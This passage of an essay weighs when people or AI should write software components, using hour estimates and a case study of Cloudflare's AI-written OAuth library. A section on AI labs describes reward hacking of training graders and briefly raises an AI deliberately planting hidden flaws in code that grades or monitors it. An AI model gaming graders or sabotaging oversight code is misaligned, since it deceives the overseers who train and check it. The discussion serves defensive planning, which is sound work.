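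No combination of checks helps much with a mistake in the specification they all rely on, such as the rule missing from Zietsman's medical records program. A team that reads less code should therefore use some of the time it saves to have the specification read by someone who didn't write it, preferably someone who knows the work the software is for.

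## Which kinds of components favour a human author

Before starting a component, a team usually knows enough about it to make a reasonable guess about whether a person or an AI should write it. The properties that matter are those that change the break-even comparison between writing the code and verifying an AI's version.

### Properties that change the comparison

AI saves the most writing when the specification is short compared with the code. A request to multiply two tables of numbers takes one sentence, while a program that does it quickly can take hundreds of lines. In an access policy, though, nearly every line records a decision that only the organisation can make. Suppose a policy has 60 rules, and each takes three minutes to decide and one minute to write down. Writing the policy by hand takes four hours, of which an AI can save at most one, and it may save nothing if someone has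 to explain every decision to it.

A long specification is no obstacle to using an AI if somebody else has already written it. An engineer can point the AI to a published internet standard in one line, so S includes only the specification work the organisation still has to do.

If a component has a good oracle (a reliable way to tell whether its output is correct), who writes it matters much less. Checking takes about as long whether a person or an AI wrote the code, so using the AI is better by roughly the writing time it saves. Without an oracle, the better choice can depend on what share of the bugs checking catches.

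That rate depends on the kind of defect. A reviewer can see the faulty line when a check is wrong, but has to know what should be there and look for it when a check is missing. Other checks are present but do nothing. FastAPI-SSO, a plugin for signing in with Google or Facebook accounts, generated a random value before sending a user to sign in, so that it could recognise the same value when the user came back. Snyk, a security company, found that the plugin just copied whatever value the returning request contained, which an attacker could choose.

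Missing checks are easier to find when a standard lists them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer tool curl, says the project has fixed more than 100 problems that AI tools found. He says such tools report, for example, code that doesn't follow the protocol's specification and code that leaves something out.

Defects in concurrent code, where several threads of work run at once, can be even harder to see because every line may be correct. If two threads take ten steps each, their steps can interleave in 184,756 orders, and perhaps only a few cause a failure. In *A look at Cloudflare's AI-coded OAuth library*, an online discussion from 2025, one developer describes using AI to write a parallel program for moving data. The program contained at least four subtle bugs that the developer thinks anyone less experienced with such code would have released. Still, AI nearly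 doubled the developer's speed on this throwaway program, whereas it added only 10% to 20% on larger, longer-lived code.

Hard-to-see defects favour a human author only if that person leaves fewer of them, or leaves ones that reviewers find more easily.

The loss from a defect depends on how much harm it does each day, how many days pass before someone notices, and how much work the repair takes. If an error on a dashboard wastes an hour a day, and someone notices after two days and fixes it in an hour, the loss is three hours. An equally harmful error that went unnoticed for six months would waste about 180 hours. Some losses, such as those from a leaked file, continue after the repair.

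If someone has to understand the component anyway, the time they need to learn the AI's code counts as part of the time spent using AI. Someone who already understands the component can also write changes quickly. Kenton Varda, the lead engineer of Cloudflare Workers, a platform for running programs on Cloudflare's servers, has generally not found that AI saves much time on the platform's core code, but he says that people who know this code less well have reported that AI helped them a lot (comment reproduced in Willison, 2025).

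A component's size matters less than one might expect, because writing time and reading time both grow with it. In the 400-line example, a person spends 1.8 minutes writing each line and 0.3 minutes reading it once. At these rates, an extra review pass takes a sixth as long as writing the code, whether the component has 400 lines or 4,000.

Frequent small changes can favour a human author. Adding one rule to a 150-line access policy might take ten minutes by hand and five with an AI. Either way, a reviewer has to check the new rule against all the others, which takes 45 minutes at 200 lines an hour. If the AI's version needs even one more reading, that reading takes far longer than the five minutes saved. With a good oracle, frequent changes can favour the AI instead, because the same tests can check every later version.

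### Eight components compared

The table applies these properties to typical examples, but particular cases can differ. For example, a script that someone meant to throw away may end up being used to decide which patients get a drug.

| Component | Specification compared with code | Oracle | Visibility of defects | Loss from a remaining defect | Must someone understand it? | Size and rate of change | Favours |
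|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway analysis script | Short | Known totals, sometimes | Fair, though wrong results can look plausible | Usually small; rerun it | No | Small; used once | AI |
| Dashboard | Short | Source data | Good | Small; easy to correct | Hardly | Medium; changes often | AI |
| Parser with a reference program | Short, if the format exists | Excellent | Good on the inputs tested | Depends on its use | Somewhat | Medium; changes with the format | AI |
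| Optimised GPU kernel | Very short | A slow, simple version | Good on the inputs tested | Moderate; replace it | Somewhat | Small; rewritten for new chips | AI |
| Database migration | Short to medium | Comparison with the old data | Good for lost records, poor for changed meanings | High; hard to undo without a backup | Yes, while it runs | Small; runs once | AI, after a rehearsal on a copy |
| Concurrent scheduling code | Medium | Weak | Poor | High; jobs stall or run twice | Yes | Medium; changes seldom | Human, if an expert is available |
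| Access policy | Nearly as long | None until someone decides each case | Poor | High; can't be undone | Yes | Small; many small changes | Close |
| Grader for an AI in training | Medium to long | Weak | Poor | High; retraining may be necessary | Yes | Small; changes often | Human |

A database migration moves data into a new structure, for example by splitting a column of full names into first names and surnames. A mistake can destroy records, so whoever writes the migration, people will want to run it on a copy first, compare the data before and after, and keep a backup. The backup limits the loss only until customers place new orders, which restoring the old data would erase. With both the test run and the backup in place, there is little reason to avoid an AI author.

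Scheduling code decides which machine runs which job. If two machines both see that a job is free and take it, the job runs twice and may charge a customer twice, even though both machines followed the same sensible-looking instructions. Tests may miss this because it depends on timing that the test machines never reproduce. Engineers on duty must also be able to work out quickly what happened. These difficulties favour a human author with experience of concurrent code, though probably not one without it.

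A grader is a program that scores an AI's answers during training, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the AI is learning to write code, the grader might run each answer and compare its output with the expected one. An answer that prints the expected output without doing the calculation would get full marks.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 uses this trick at first, and each round of training multiplies the odds of it by 1.1. After 100 rounds, about 93% of answers use it. Someone who read 100 answers before training began would have had only a 10% chance of seeing even one. Trying the grader on typical answers is therefore a weak check, because training can make a very rare flaw common. The lab may then have to discard the model and train it again. (An AI author that left such a flaw deliberately would be a further problem.)

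### The GPU kernel and the access policy in hours

A GPU kernel is a short program that runs on many parts of a graphics chip at once. A simple version of matrix multiplication is a few lines of nested loops. The fast version has to divide the work among thousands of threads and keep the right numbers in the chip's fastest memory, so it takes much longer to write. But both versions should give the same answer, apart from tiny rounding differences.

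In this invented example, an expert needs 40 hours to write the kernel by hand, or 3 hours to specify it and direct an AI. Either way, the team spends 3 hours reading the code and 4 hours building tests that compare the fast version with the simple one, including on awkwardly sized inputs.

The access policy has 150 lines, so one review pass takes 0.75 hours. The organisation accepts at most 0.05 remaining defects on average, a tenth of what it accepted in the 400-line example. A human author takes 6 hours and leaves 2 defects, and reviewers find half of the remaining defects in each pass. If an AI writes the code, specifying the policy takes 1.5 hours, the code starts with 3 defects, and reviewers find 30% of the remaining defects in each pass.

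| Component and author | Writing or specifying (hours) | Comparison tests (hours) | Reading (hours) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel, human | 40 | 4 | 3 | 47 |
| GPU kernel, AI | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Access policy, human | 6 | None | 4.5 (6 passes) | 10.5 |
| Access policy, AI | 1.5 | None | 9 (12 passes) | 10.5 |

Large errors in these numbers would not change the result for the kernel. If the AI's code took ten times as long to read, the AI route would take 37 hours, still 10 fewer than writing by hand.

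The human and AI routes tie for the policy, but small changes can make one faster than the other. If the detection rate for the AI's defects falls below about 0.29, reviewers need a thirteenth pass and the human route becomes faster. At a rate of 0.2, the AI route takes 15.75 hours. If reviewers find the AI's defects as easily as the person's, the AI route takes only 6 hours.

The loss from a defect matters too. Suppose reviewers stop once another pass would take more time than it saves, and the total for each route includes the expected loss from remaining defects. The routes tie when each remaining defect causes a loss of about 28 hours. If the loss is one hour per defect, the AI route totals 4.4 hours and the human route 7.8. If it is 1,000 hours, which is plausible when the policy protects customers' files, the AI route totals 18.9 hours and the human route 15.2.

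All these figures assume a constant detection rate. Under Harel and Kantorowitz's rule, the human's policy would need 39 passes and the AI's 59, so a team that wants this few defects needs some other kind of check whether a human or an AI writes the policy.

### Cloudflare's OAuth library

Cloudflare's OAuth library has been an unusually public test of how well review works on security code. OAuth is a standard that lets people give an app limited access to their account with another service, called the provider, without sharing their password. The app sends the user to the provider with a request that includes a redirect address. If the user approves, the provider sends them back to that address with a temporary code, which the app exchanges for an access token. Apps register their redirect addresses in advance, and a provider that doesn't check the requested address against them may send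 the code to an attacker's website.

Varda began the library, which handles the provider's side, in February 2025. A version of Claude that is now several generations old wrote most of it, though Varda was sceptical of AI and had expected to laugh at the results. According to the library's documentation, security experts reviewed every line and compared it with the relevant standards. Cloudflare described the library that March as "very new, prerelease software".

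Cloudflare published the prompts along with the code, so anyone can see some of the problems found in review. The library encrypts some user data so only someone with a valid token can read it. At one point Claude's code stored a spare copy of the encryption key next to the data, which defeated the purpose of the encryption, and Varda had the copy removed.

Claude also made a subtler mistake when it protected the key with a hash of the token, a scrambled version that nobody can turn back into the original. The library already used the same hash as the token's ID and stored it beside the protected key, so anyone who could read the storage could unlock everything. Varda noticed and asked for a different hash. Claude then chose a deliberately slow method designed for weak passwords, which Varda also replaced because the tokens were already long and random.

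On 1 May 2025, two vulnerabilities that review had missed became public. OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025) explains that the library failed to check the redirect address when an app first asked for access. It checked the address later, when the app exchanged its code for a token, but the earlier check matters much more. An attacker could exploit the flaw only if the victim had approved an app before, visited a malicious website, and used a service that approved returning apps automatically, as many do.

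The other vulnerability concerned PKCE, an extra safeguard against stolen codes. The app generates a secret, sends a scrambled version of it with the first request, and has to send the original when it exchanges the code, so a thief who has only the code can't use it. According to OSV's *GHSA-qgp8-v765-qxx9* (2025), an attacker could make the library skip this check.

Cloudflare fixed both problems in the next version. Miggo, a security company, says the redirect fix compares the address with the registered ones and includes a test that an invalid address gets rejected. By mid-2026, stack.watch's *Workers Oauth Provider CloudFlare Workers Oauth Provider* listed no further vulnerabilities for that year. This is mildly reassuring because plenty of sceptics had read the code by then, but the list includes only vulnerabilities that people found and published.

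### What outside experts thought

Neil Madden, a security engineer who wrote a book on the subject and spent years in the group that maintains OAuth, looked briefly at the library in June 2025 and pointed out a few bugs. Madden was fairly impressed at first. The code had a sensible structure, and Madden mostly liked the encryption, which the engineers had designed and Claude had written.

Madden thought the tests were nowhere near good enough. They covered basic functions, but he thought a critical login service should at least have a test for everything the standard says a provider must or must not do. Testing each requirement would have covered the missing redirect check.

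Madden also found that the library generated token IDs with a slight bias. Programmers often cause this by taking a random number from 0 to 255, dividing by 62 and using the remainder to choose one of 62 letters and digits. Because 256 isn't a multiple of 62, eight of the characters come up 5 times in 256 and the rest only 4. The bias was too small for an attacker to exploit, but it made Madden doubt the claim that experts had carefully reviewed every line. The project's history added to that doubt, because it showed that one developer had added 21 changes directly to the shared code on the first day with no sign of review.

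Some problems came from people. The engineers had chosen very permissive settings for which websites could contact the service. They also apparently asked Claude how to support a certain kind of app, and it suggested a method that the latest version of OAuth had dropped. The library had a switch to turn that method off, but checked the switch only in an optional function and not when it issued a token, where the check was needed.

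Madden wouldn't have recommended the library for use yet and would rather write such an important component by hand. Madden argued that people need a clear idea of the code they expect before they can judge an AI's work, and that they often get this only by having built something similar themselves.

Ory's *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto* is harsher, though its author founded a company whose products compete with the library. It argues that experts have to build a detailed understanding of AI-written code, only for the next prompt to change much of that code. It recommends using established libraries instead. For a standard component, a library that thousands of people have already tested may be a better choice than either writing the code yourself or verifying an AI's version.

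Ory and Madden disagree about whether one part of the code is a defect. The library derives its encryption keys using a fixed value that anyone can read in the source code. Ory calls this a critical flaw, while Madden considers the design fine because the value doesn't need to be secret. A team that gets two such reviews has to spend more expert time deciding which is right, and the break-even comparison should include that time in V.

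### How much time the library took

Varda, who posts on the forum Hacker News as kentonv, estimates that the library took a few days with AI and would have taken a few weeks, perhaps months, by hand. One commenter objected that the project's history covered about three weeks. Varda replied that he did a large amount of work on the library on only about five of those days, and that he had many other duties at the time. He also called the project "a pretty ideal use case", because it implemented a well-known standard on a well-known platform with a clear specification. In the terms used earlier, other people had already done most of the work counted in S.

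Developers' estimates of time saved can be badly wrong, as METR's first trial showed. But another developer in the same discussion had written a similar provider by hand, with some AI help on the documentation. That took about two weeks full-time, and the testing was unfinished. If Varda's five days were full working days, AI saved very roughly 40 hours by comparison.

The library had about 2,600 lines of code, excluding tests. At 200 lines an hour, each reading takes 13 hours, so the team could have used those 40 hours for three more readings. If each reading has a 30% chance of catching the missing redirect check, three would catch it about two-thirds of the time. The test that Cloudflare added with the fix would have caught it every time, and probably takes less than an hour to write. The team could have spent some of the time it saved on tests and still finished well ahead.

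### Would a human author have made the same mistakes?

According to the note in OSV's advisory, Varda thought a lot about the requirement to check redirect addresses while designing the library, then forgot to make sure the check was in the code: "he knew what he was doing but flubbed it". More knowledge of OAuth therefore wouldn't have helped him, and people also forget things in code they write themselves.

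Writing the code might still have reminded him. Someone who writes the function that receives an app's request has to do something with the redirect address, which is a natural time to ask whether that address is permitted. A reviewer can read the same code without asking. The later check may have made the problem easier to miss, since anyone searching the code for a redirect check would have found one. In the discussion of Madden's assessment, a commenter similarly argues that people who write code have to slow down and attend to details, while readers become less critical once the code resembles what they expect.

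But people were making similar mistakes before AI wrote much code. Innocenti and colleagues (2023) found vulnerabilities in how existing OAuth services validated redirect addresses, and traced them to requirements that the standard doesn't fully specify. Madden recalls hundreds of security bugs in the OAuth software of a previous employer, ForgeRock, despite expert review and hundreds of thousands of automated tests. That software did far more than Cloudflare's library, so the totals aren't comparable, but careful people clearly leave many of these defects. When asked whether Claude's code was worse than a person's would have been, Madden answered "probably not".

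The mistakes in the encryption are better evidence for having a human write the code. Varda recognised the spare key and the reused hash as soon as he saw them, so he probably wouldn't have written either. But review caught both, so they wasted time without compromising security. A less experienced engineer might have missed them in review, but might also have made the same mistakes when writing the code.

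This is one library by one experienced engineer, with an old model, and nobody wrote a second version by hand for comparison. Still, it suggests that the assumption in the access policy example that reviewers find half of the person's defects in each pass but only 30% of the AI's may favour the human author too much. If most of the defects are missing checks, they may be equally hard to see in both versions. If reviewers find 30% per pass in each, the human's policy needs 11 passes instead of 6, and the human route takes 14.25 hours, compared with 10.5 for the AI route.

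The routes would tie again only if the human author left about 0.4 defects on average, a seventh of the AI's 3. Madden knows many engineers who would have done a better job on the OAuth library because they are extremely diligent. An organisation would have to measure whether any of them leaves only a seventh as many defects as a current AI before it set aside their time for writing access policies.

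## How an AI lab can choose what to reserve for human authors

Engineers at AI labs already decide task by task what to write themselves. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their work with Claude and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). They mostly gave Claude work that was simple, self-contained, low-stakes or easy to check. One praised it for everything where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort", which is nearly the break-even comparison.

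They kept tasks that would take as long to explain as to do. One engineer probably wouldn't bother with Claude for anything that took less than ten minutes. Another knew a lot about the team's code that Claude didn't, and found it quicker to do the work than to perfect a prompt. In these cases S, the time spent specifying, is about as large as W, the time spent writing. People also kept most high-level design, and decisions that depended on knowing the organisation. Some reported that a task took them much longer with Claude, usually because they had to debug and understand its code.

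More than half of respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. The survey didn't define the phrase, so some may have taken "fully" to mean without any checking, and others to mean with a quick look. It also offered answers only in bands of 20 percentage points, so someone who could delegate nothing gave the same answer as someone who could delegate a fifth. The answers weren't anonymous, and the models were several generations older than today's.

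EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers had to approve it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. These figures can both be true, because a person can steer a change without writing any of its code. The 88% therefore doesn't measure how much code people wrote.

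*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI finished 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. Choosing what to reserve for human authors is easy when an agent fails a task outright, since a person has to do much of the work anyway, but harder for components that an agent can finish.

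*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes how Google engineers left an AI running for 11 hours to speed up a large program with nearly 17,000 tests. The engineers released two of the AI's optimisations and rejected four in review. The run was still worthwhile, because the program still worked without the rejected four, and the two they released cut the preparation time for long sessions by about 40%. However, if a lab rejects an access policy written by an AI, it still needs one.

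If individuals make these choices, they may keep the work they enjoy and give AI the rest. One of Anthropic's engineers was less likely to use Claude the more exciting the task was, and respondents said that 44% of the work they did with Claude was work they wouldn't have enjoyed. If everyone chose this way, people would write the interesting components and AI would write the dull ones, such as an access policy with 60 rules.

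### Code that judges its own author

Unlike most companies, AI labs have code that judges, trains or restricts the AI that would write it. Besides graders, this code includes scorers for the evaluations that a lab consults before releasing a model, access rules for the AI's agents, and monitors that flag actions for a person to review.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, called AI that helps design, train and debug its successors a major factor in the lab's recent progress. A month earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It also found that people were still involved in the parts that AI was automating.

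Ordinary mistakes can do unusual damage in code that grades an AI during training. Suppose a training task asks for the average of a list, and the AI tends to leave out the zeros. If the same AI writes the grader, it may make the same mistake there, and the grader will mark wrong answers as right. Training on those grades then makes the mistake more common. A person writing the grader would also make mistakes, but those mistakes would be less likely to match the AI's.

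A defect in one component can also cause defects in others. Suppose AI writes 500 components a quarter for a lab, with an average of 0.5 remaining defects each. If each defect wastes four hours, the lab loses 1,000 hours a quarter. If a faulty grader makes the next model leave 5% more defects, the lab loses another 50 hours every quarter until it finds the fault and retrains the model. The 5% is only a guess, but a faulty dashboard has no comparable effect.

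Some of these faults are also easy to overlook. If an evaluation scorer is too strict, the team that built the model will probably complain about the low scores, but fewer people have a reason to investigate good scores from a scorer that is too lenient.

Studies of review mostly measure how often people find honest mistakes, so a lab can't assume that reviewers would catch deliberately hidden defects at the same rate. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* discusses how much new security-critical code a lab would need if AI agents did most of its research, but doesn't reach a definite answer.

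### A ranked list and a budget

A lab could rank its components to decide which ones to reserve for human authors. For each component, it would estimate the total hours required if a person writes the code and if an AI does, including the hours it expects to lose to remaining defects. It would then divide the hours saved by having a person write the component by the hours that person would spend writing it. Starting with the highest ratio, the lab would reserve components until it had used up the writing hours it set aside.

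A lab that spent an hour on the estimate for each of its 2,000 components would need 2,000 hours. It can shorten the list by asking whether each component has a reliable way to check its output and whether a mistake in it would do little harm. If either answer is yes, AI can write the component. This screening takes about 33 hours at a minute per component, and perhaps 20 or 30 components remain for a proper estimate.

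The table below uses invented numbers for five components. "Work" is everything people do before release, and "loss" is the expected loss from remaining defects, in hours.

| Component | Hours of writing by hand | Human route (work + loss) | AI route (work + loss) | Hours saved by hand | Saved per hour of writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access rules for agents | 20 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 40 + 80 = 120 | 40 | 2.0 |
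| Grader | 60 | 80 + 80 = 160 | 50 + 200 = 250 | 90 | 1.5 |
| Evaluation scorer | 40 | 55 + 50 = 105 | 35 + 100 = 135 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Job scheduler | 120 | 160 + 50 = 210 | 120 + 150 = 270 | 60 | 0.5 |
| GPU kernel | 40 | 47 + 0 = 47 | 10 + 0 = 10 | −37 | Below zero |

A person spends 60 hours writing the grader, and colleagues spend 20 hours checking it. An average of 0.1 defects remain, and each wastes the equivalent of 800 hours, mostly in training, so the expected loss is 80 hours. With an AI author, people spend 15 hours specifying the grader and 35 checking it, but an average of 0.25 defects remain, so the expected loss is 200 hours. Both figures assume the team has already done every check that finds enough defects to justify the time it takes. If it hasn't, it should do more checking before it considers writing the grader by hand.

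Suppose the lab sets aside 200 hours a quarter. The access rules, the grader and the evaluation scorer take 120 hours to write and save 160 hours. The scheduler is next, but writing it would take 120 hours and only 80 are left.

When components are this large, the lab can sometimes save more time by departing from the list. If it reserves the scheduler instead of the evaluation scorer, it uses exactly 200 hours and saves 190. It may do even better by splitting the scheduler, since most of the difficult defects are probably in the part that lets a machine claim a job. If that part takes 50 hours to write and accounts for 50 of the 60 hours saved by reserving the whole scheduler, the lab can reserve it along with the first three components. That takes 170 hours, saves 210, and leaves 30 hours for later changes.

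The GPU kernel stays with the AI however large the budget is, because it has an excellent oracle.

A fixed budget of hours for writing code by hand protects those hours from deadline pressure. In this example, writing by hand never reduces the work before release, and for the grader it adds 30 hours. The savings come from avoiding losses, which may arrive a year later and fall on another team, so a manager with a deadline has good reason to choose the AI every time. If writing a component by hand also reduces the work before release, it doesn't have to compete for the budget, as long as someone capable is free to write it.

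People who write reserved code could spend those hours on review instead. In a newsletter, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes a paper's argument that once machines can do most work, the scarce resource will be "human verification bandwidth", people's capacity to check results and take responsibility for them. Reserving the evaluation scorer takes 20 more hours of work than having AI write it, and avoids 50 hours of expected loss. If spending those 20 hours reviewing other components would avoid more than 50 hours of expected loss, the lab should have AI write the scorer.

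The ranking depends on estimates, and the most important ones are the least certain. If the AI's grader had 0.14 remaining defects instead of 0.25, the two routes would be about equal. If it had 0.1, as the person's does, having the AI write it would save 30 hours. A lab should calculate the ranking with a low and a high figure for each estimate, and begin with components whose results stay above zero in both cases. It can also have a person and an AI each write one small component from the list to check whether its estimates are roughly right.

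### What counts as human-written

Most code editors now suggest code as people type, so a lab needs to define "written by a person". Only requiring people to type the code themselves would achieve little. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who retyped the AI's code learned no more from it than people who pasted it.

A better rule is that a person makes every decision in a reserved component. Suppose an engineer is writing the code that lets managers read their team's files. After the engineer types "if", the editor suggests a complete condition that compares the manager's team with the file's team. It looks right, and the engineer accepts it without asking what should happen to files that two teams share. The AI's suggestion then determines who can read those files, even though the engineer wrote every other line. The lab should turn off such suggestions for reserved components. It can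 leave on tools that fix spacing or complete a name already used in the file, since these don't affect who gets access.

AI can still answer questions about the programming language and review the finished code, since AI reviewers find some problems that people miss. It can also write tests, because if it gets a test wrong, the person's code will probably fail it and someone will look into it. The author shouldn't change the code just to make a doubtful test pass.

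The lab can enforce part of this automatically by denying agents permission to change the reserved files. But it can't tell from finished code whether the author copied it from a chat window. Some developers in METR's second experiment refused to work without AI, and an engineer with 30 hours to do 60 hours of work will be tempted to use it. Realistic deadlines are probably the best protection. Reviewers can also ask the author why a rule exists and what would happen without it. An author who made the decision should be able to answer, even if they had AI tools open at the time.

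### AI-written code underneath

Almost every component depends on other code. If an AI-written library looks up the wrong team for an employee, even access rules that a person wrote carefully will give the wrong people access. But writing all the underlying code by hand, down to the operating system, would be absurd.

Writing the component by hand still helps. Suppose the libraries under the grader have 0.3 remaining defects that could affect it. The total is then 0.55 with an AI-written grader and 0.4 with a human-written one. Writing the grader by hand still removes 0.15 defects and saves as many hours as before, but it reduces the total by only 27%. A lab that looked at the grader alone would expect a 60% reduction and may think it is much safer than it is.

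The lab should therefore list the libraries separately. Some will be old and widely used, and these can stay as they are because other people found their defects years ago. An AI-written library that only the grader uses may need a human author more than the grader does. The author can also reduce the problem by depending on less code. For example, access rules that need only an employee's team and a file's owner can use two simple lookups, which someone can check thoroughly, instead of a general library with hundreds of functions.

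### Upkeep and fading skills

A reserved component goes on using hours after someone has written it. Suppose the lab spends its 200 hours in the first quarter, and every quarter a fifth of the reserved code needs rewriting. In the second quarter, upkeep takes 40 hours and leaves 160 for new components. In the third it takes 72. After a year, the reserve contains code that would take about 590 hours to write, and it can never grow beyond 1,000, because at that size upkeep takes all 200 hours:

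largest reserve = hours per quarter / share rewritten per quarter

At 1.8 minutes a line, the rate in the 400-line example, 1,000 hours covers about 33,000 lines. If only 5% of the code needed rewriting each quarter, the same hours could support four times as much code. A lab can reserve more code by keeping the parts that change often small and separate from the rest. For example, it can keep the list of teams in a data file and reserve the code that applies it.

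The ranking should also count upkeep. If writing changes by hand saves as much per hour as writing the original did, a component keeps its rank but uses more of the budget. The grader takes 60 hours in the first quarter and 12 in each later one, for a total of 144 over two years.

A reserved component also needs more than one person who knows it. If its only author leaves, the lab loses the understanding that came from writing it. The main reviewer is the natural second person because they have spent hours reading the code. They can also write some of the later changes themselves.

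The lab also needs a rule for emergencies. If the scheduler fails at night and neither of the two engineers is available, the lab can let an agent write a temporary repair rather than leave the scheduler broken, then have a person replace the repair within a week. Without the replacement requirement, temporary repairs will gradually accumulate in the reserved component.

People who seldom write code may also get worse at it. Some engineers Anthropic interviewed worried about this, and the report calls it a "paradox of supervision" because supervising Claude takes the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it. One security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which someone with less experience might have accepted. Other engineers weren't worried, including one who admitted to losing skills but no longer needed them and expected to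 be able to get them back.

A lab that plans to have people write its graders in two years will need people who can still do it, even if the optimists are right about most code. Spreading 200 hours a quarter over 20 engineers gives each of them only ten hours of practice. Four engineers would get 50 hours each, but the lab would then depend heavily on those four.

Some of Anthropic's engineers keep in practice by occasionally solving a problem without Claude, even when they know it could do the job. A lab can make room for this with little extra time by choosing components that take about as long to write by hand as to generate with an AI and verify. The 150-line access policy in the earlier example took 10.5 hours either way, so having a person write it adds no time on average. It is also safer to discover that someone is out of practice on a component like this than on a grader whose mistakes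 each waste 800 hours.

### When the AI is the better author

The table assumes that the person leaves fewer defects than the AI, but many people won't. If the grader's human author left 0.2 defects instead of 0.1, writing the grader by hand would save 10 hours instead of 90. At 0.25 defects, the same as the AI, writing it by hand would take 30 hours more than using the AI.

The lab should therefore reserve a component for people who have shown they write that kind of code well. Seniority is a poor substitute, because an excellent machine learning researcher may know little about, for example, concurrent code. In the earlier comparison, a human author was the better choice for concurrent code only if an expert was available. If the lab has no suitable person, it can spend the hours on the specification, on different kinds of checks, or on reducing the damage a defect can do. For instance,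 someone could read a sample of the highest-scoring answers every day during training, so that a fault in the grader wastes a day instead of a month.

The lab can also use both a human and an AI author. Once a person has written the grader, an AI can write a second version from the same specification, and the lab can automatically run both on thousands of answers. People then look only at the answers that the two versions score differently. This won't reveal mistakes that both versions share, but the AI's different habits help expose the ones they don't. The second version needs little review because nobody will use it in training.

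### Taking components off the list

AI models improve quickly, so any list of reserved components will go out of date. The share of Anthropic's internal Claude Code sessions that involved design or planning rose from 1% to 10% between February and August 2025, even though people said they mostly kept this work for themselves. Many of them said the boundary between what they delegated and what they kept was shifting. A lab could give each reservation an end date, perhaps six months away, and renew it only if a new estimate still supports using a human author.

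A new check can lower a component's priority for human authorship even if the AI doesn't change. Suppose the lab finds a 20-hour check that halves the remaining defects in the grader, whether a human or the AI wrote it. The human route then takes 140 hours and the AI route 170. Having a human write the grader now saves 30 hours instead of 90, or 0.5 hours per hour of writing, which ranks it below the evaluation scorer.

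Small differences aren't a good reason to switch. Suppose a new model leaves 0.12 defects in the grader, which brings the AI route down to 146 hours, 14 fewer than the human route. The lab expects to save those 14 hours by letting the AI write the next version, but if the estimate is wrong and a person has to write the grader after all, it loses at least the 60 hours that takes. On these numbers, switching is worthwhile only if the chance of having to go back is below about one in five.

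The handover itself can be fairly safe, because the lab has a trusted version to compare with. For the access rules, a program can run the old and new versions on every combination of agent and file. With 1,000 agents and 100,000 files, that is 100 million combinations, which take less than two minutes at a million a second. People then read only the cases where the results differ. The comparison won't catch any mistakes in the old version that the new one repeats, and the old version stops being a useful reference once the rules change. The lab should therefore compare the two before anyone changes the rules, and turn the cases that people have settled into permanent tests.
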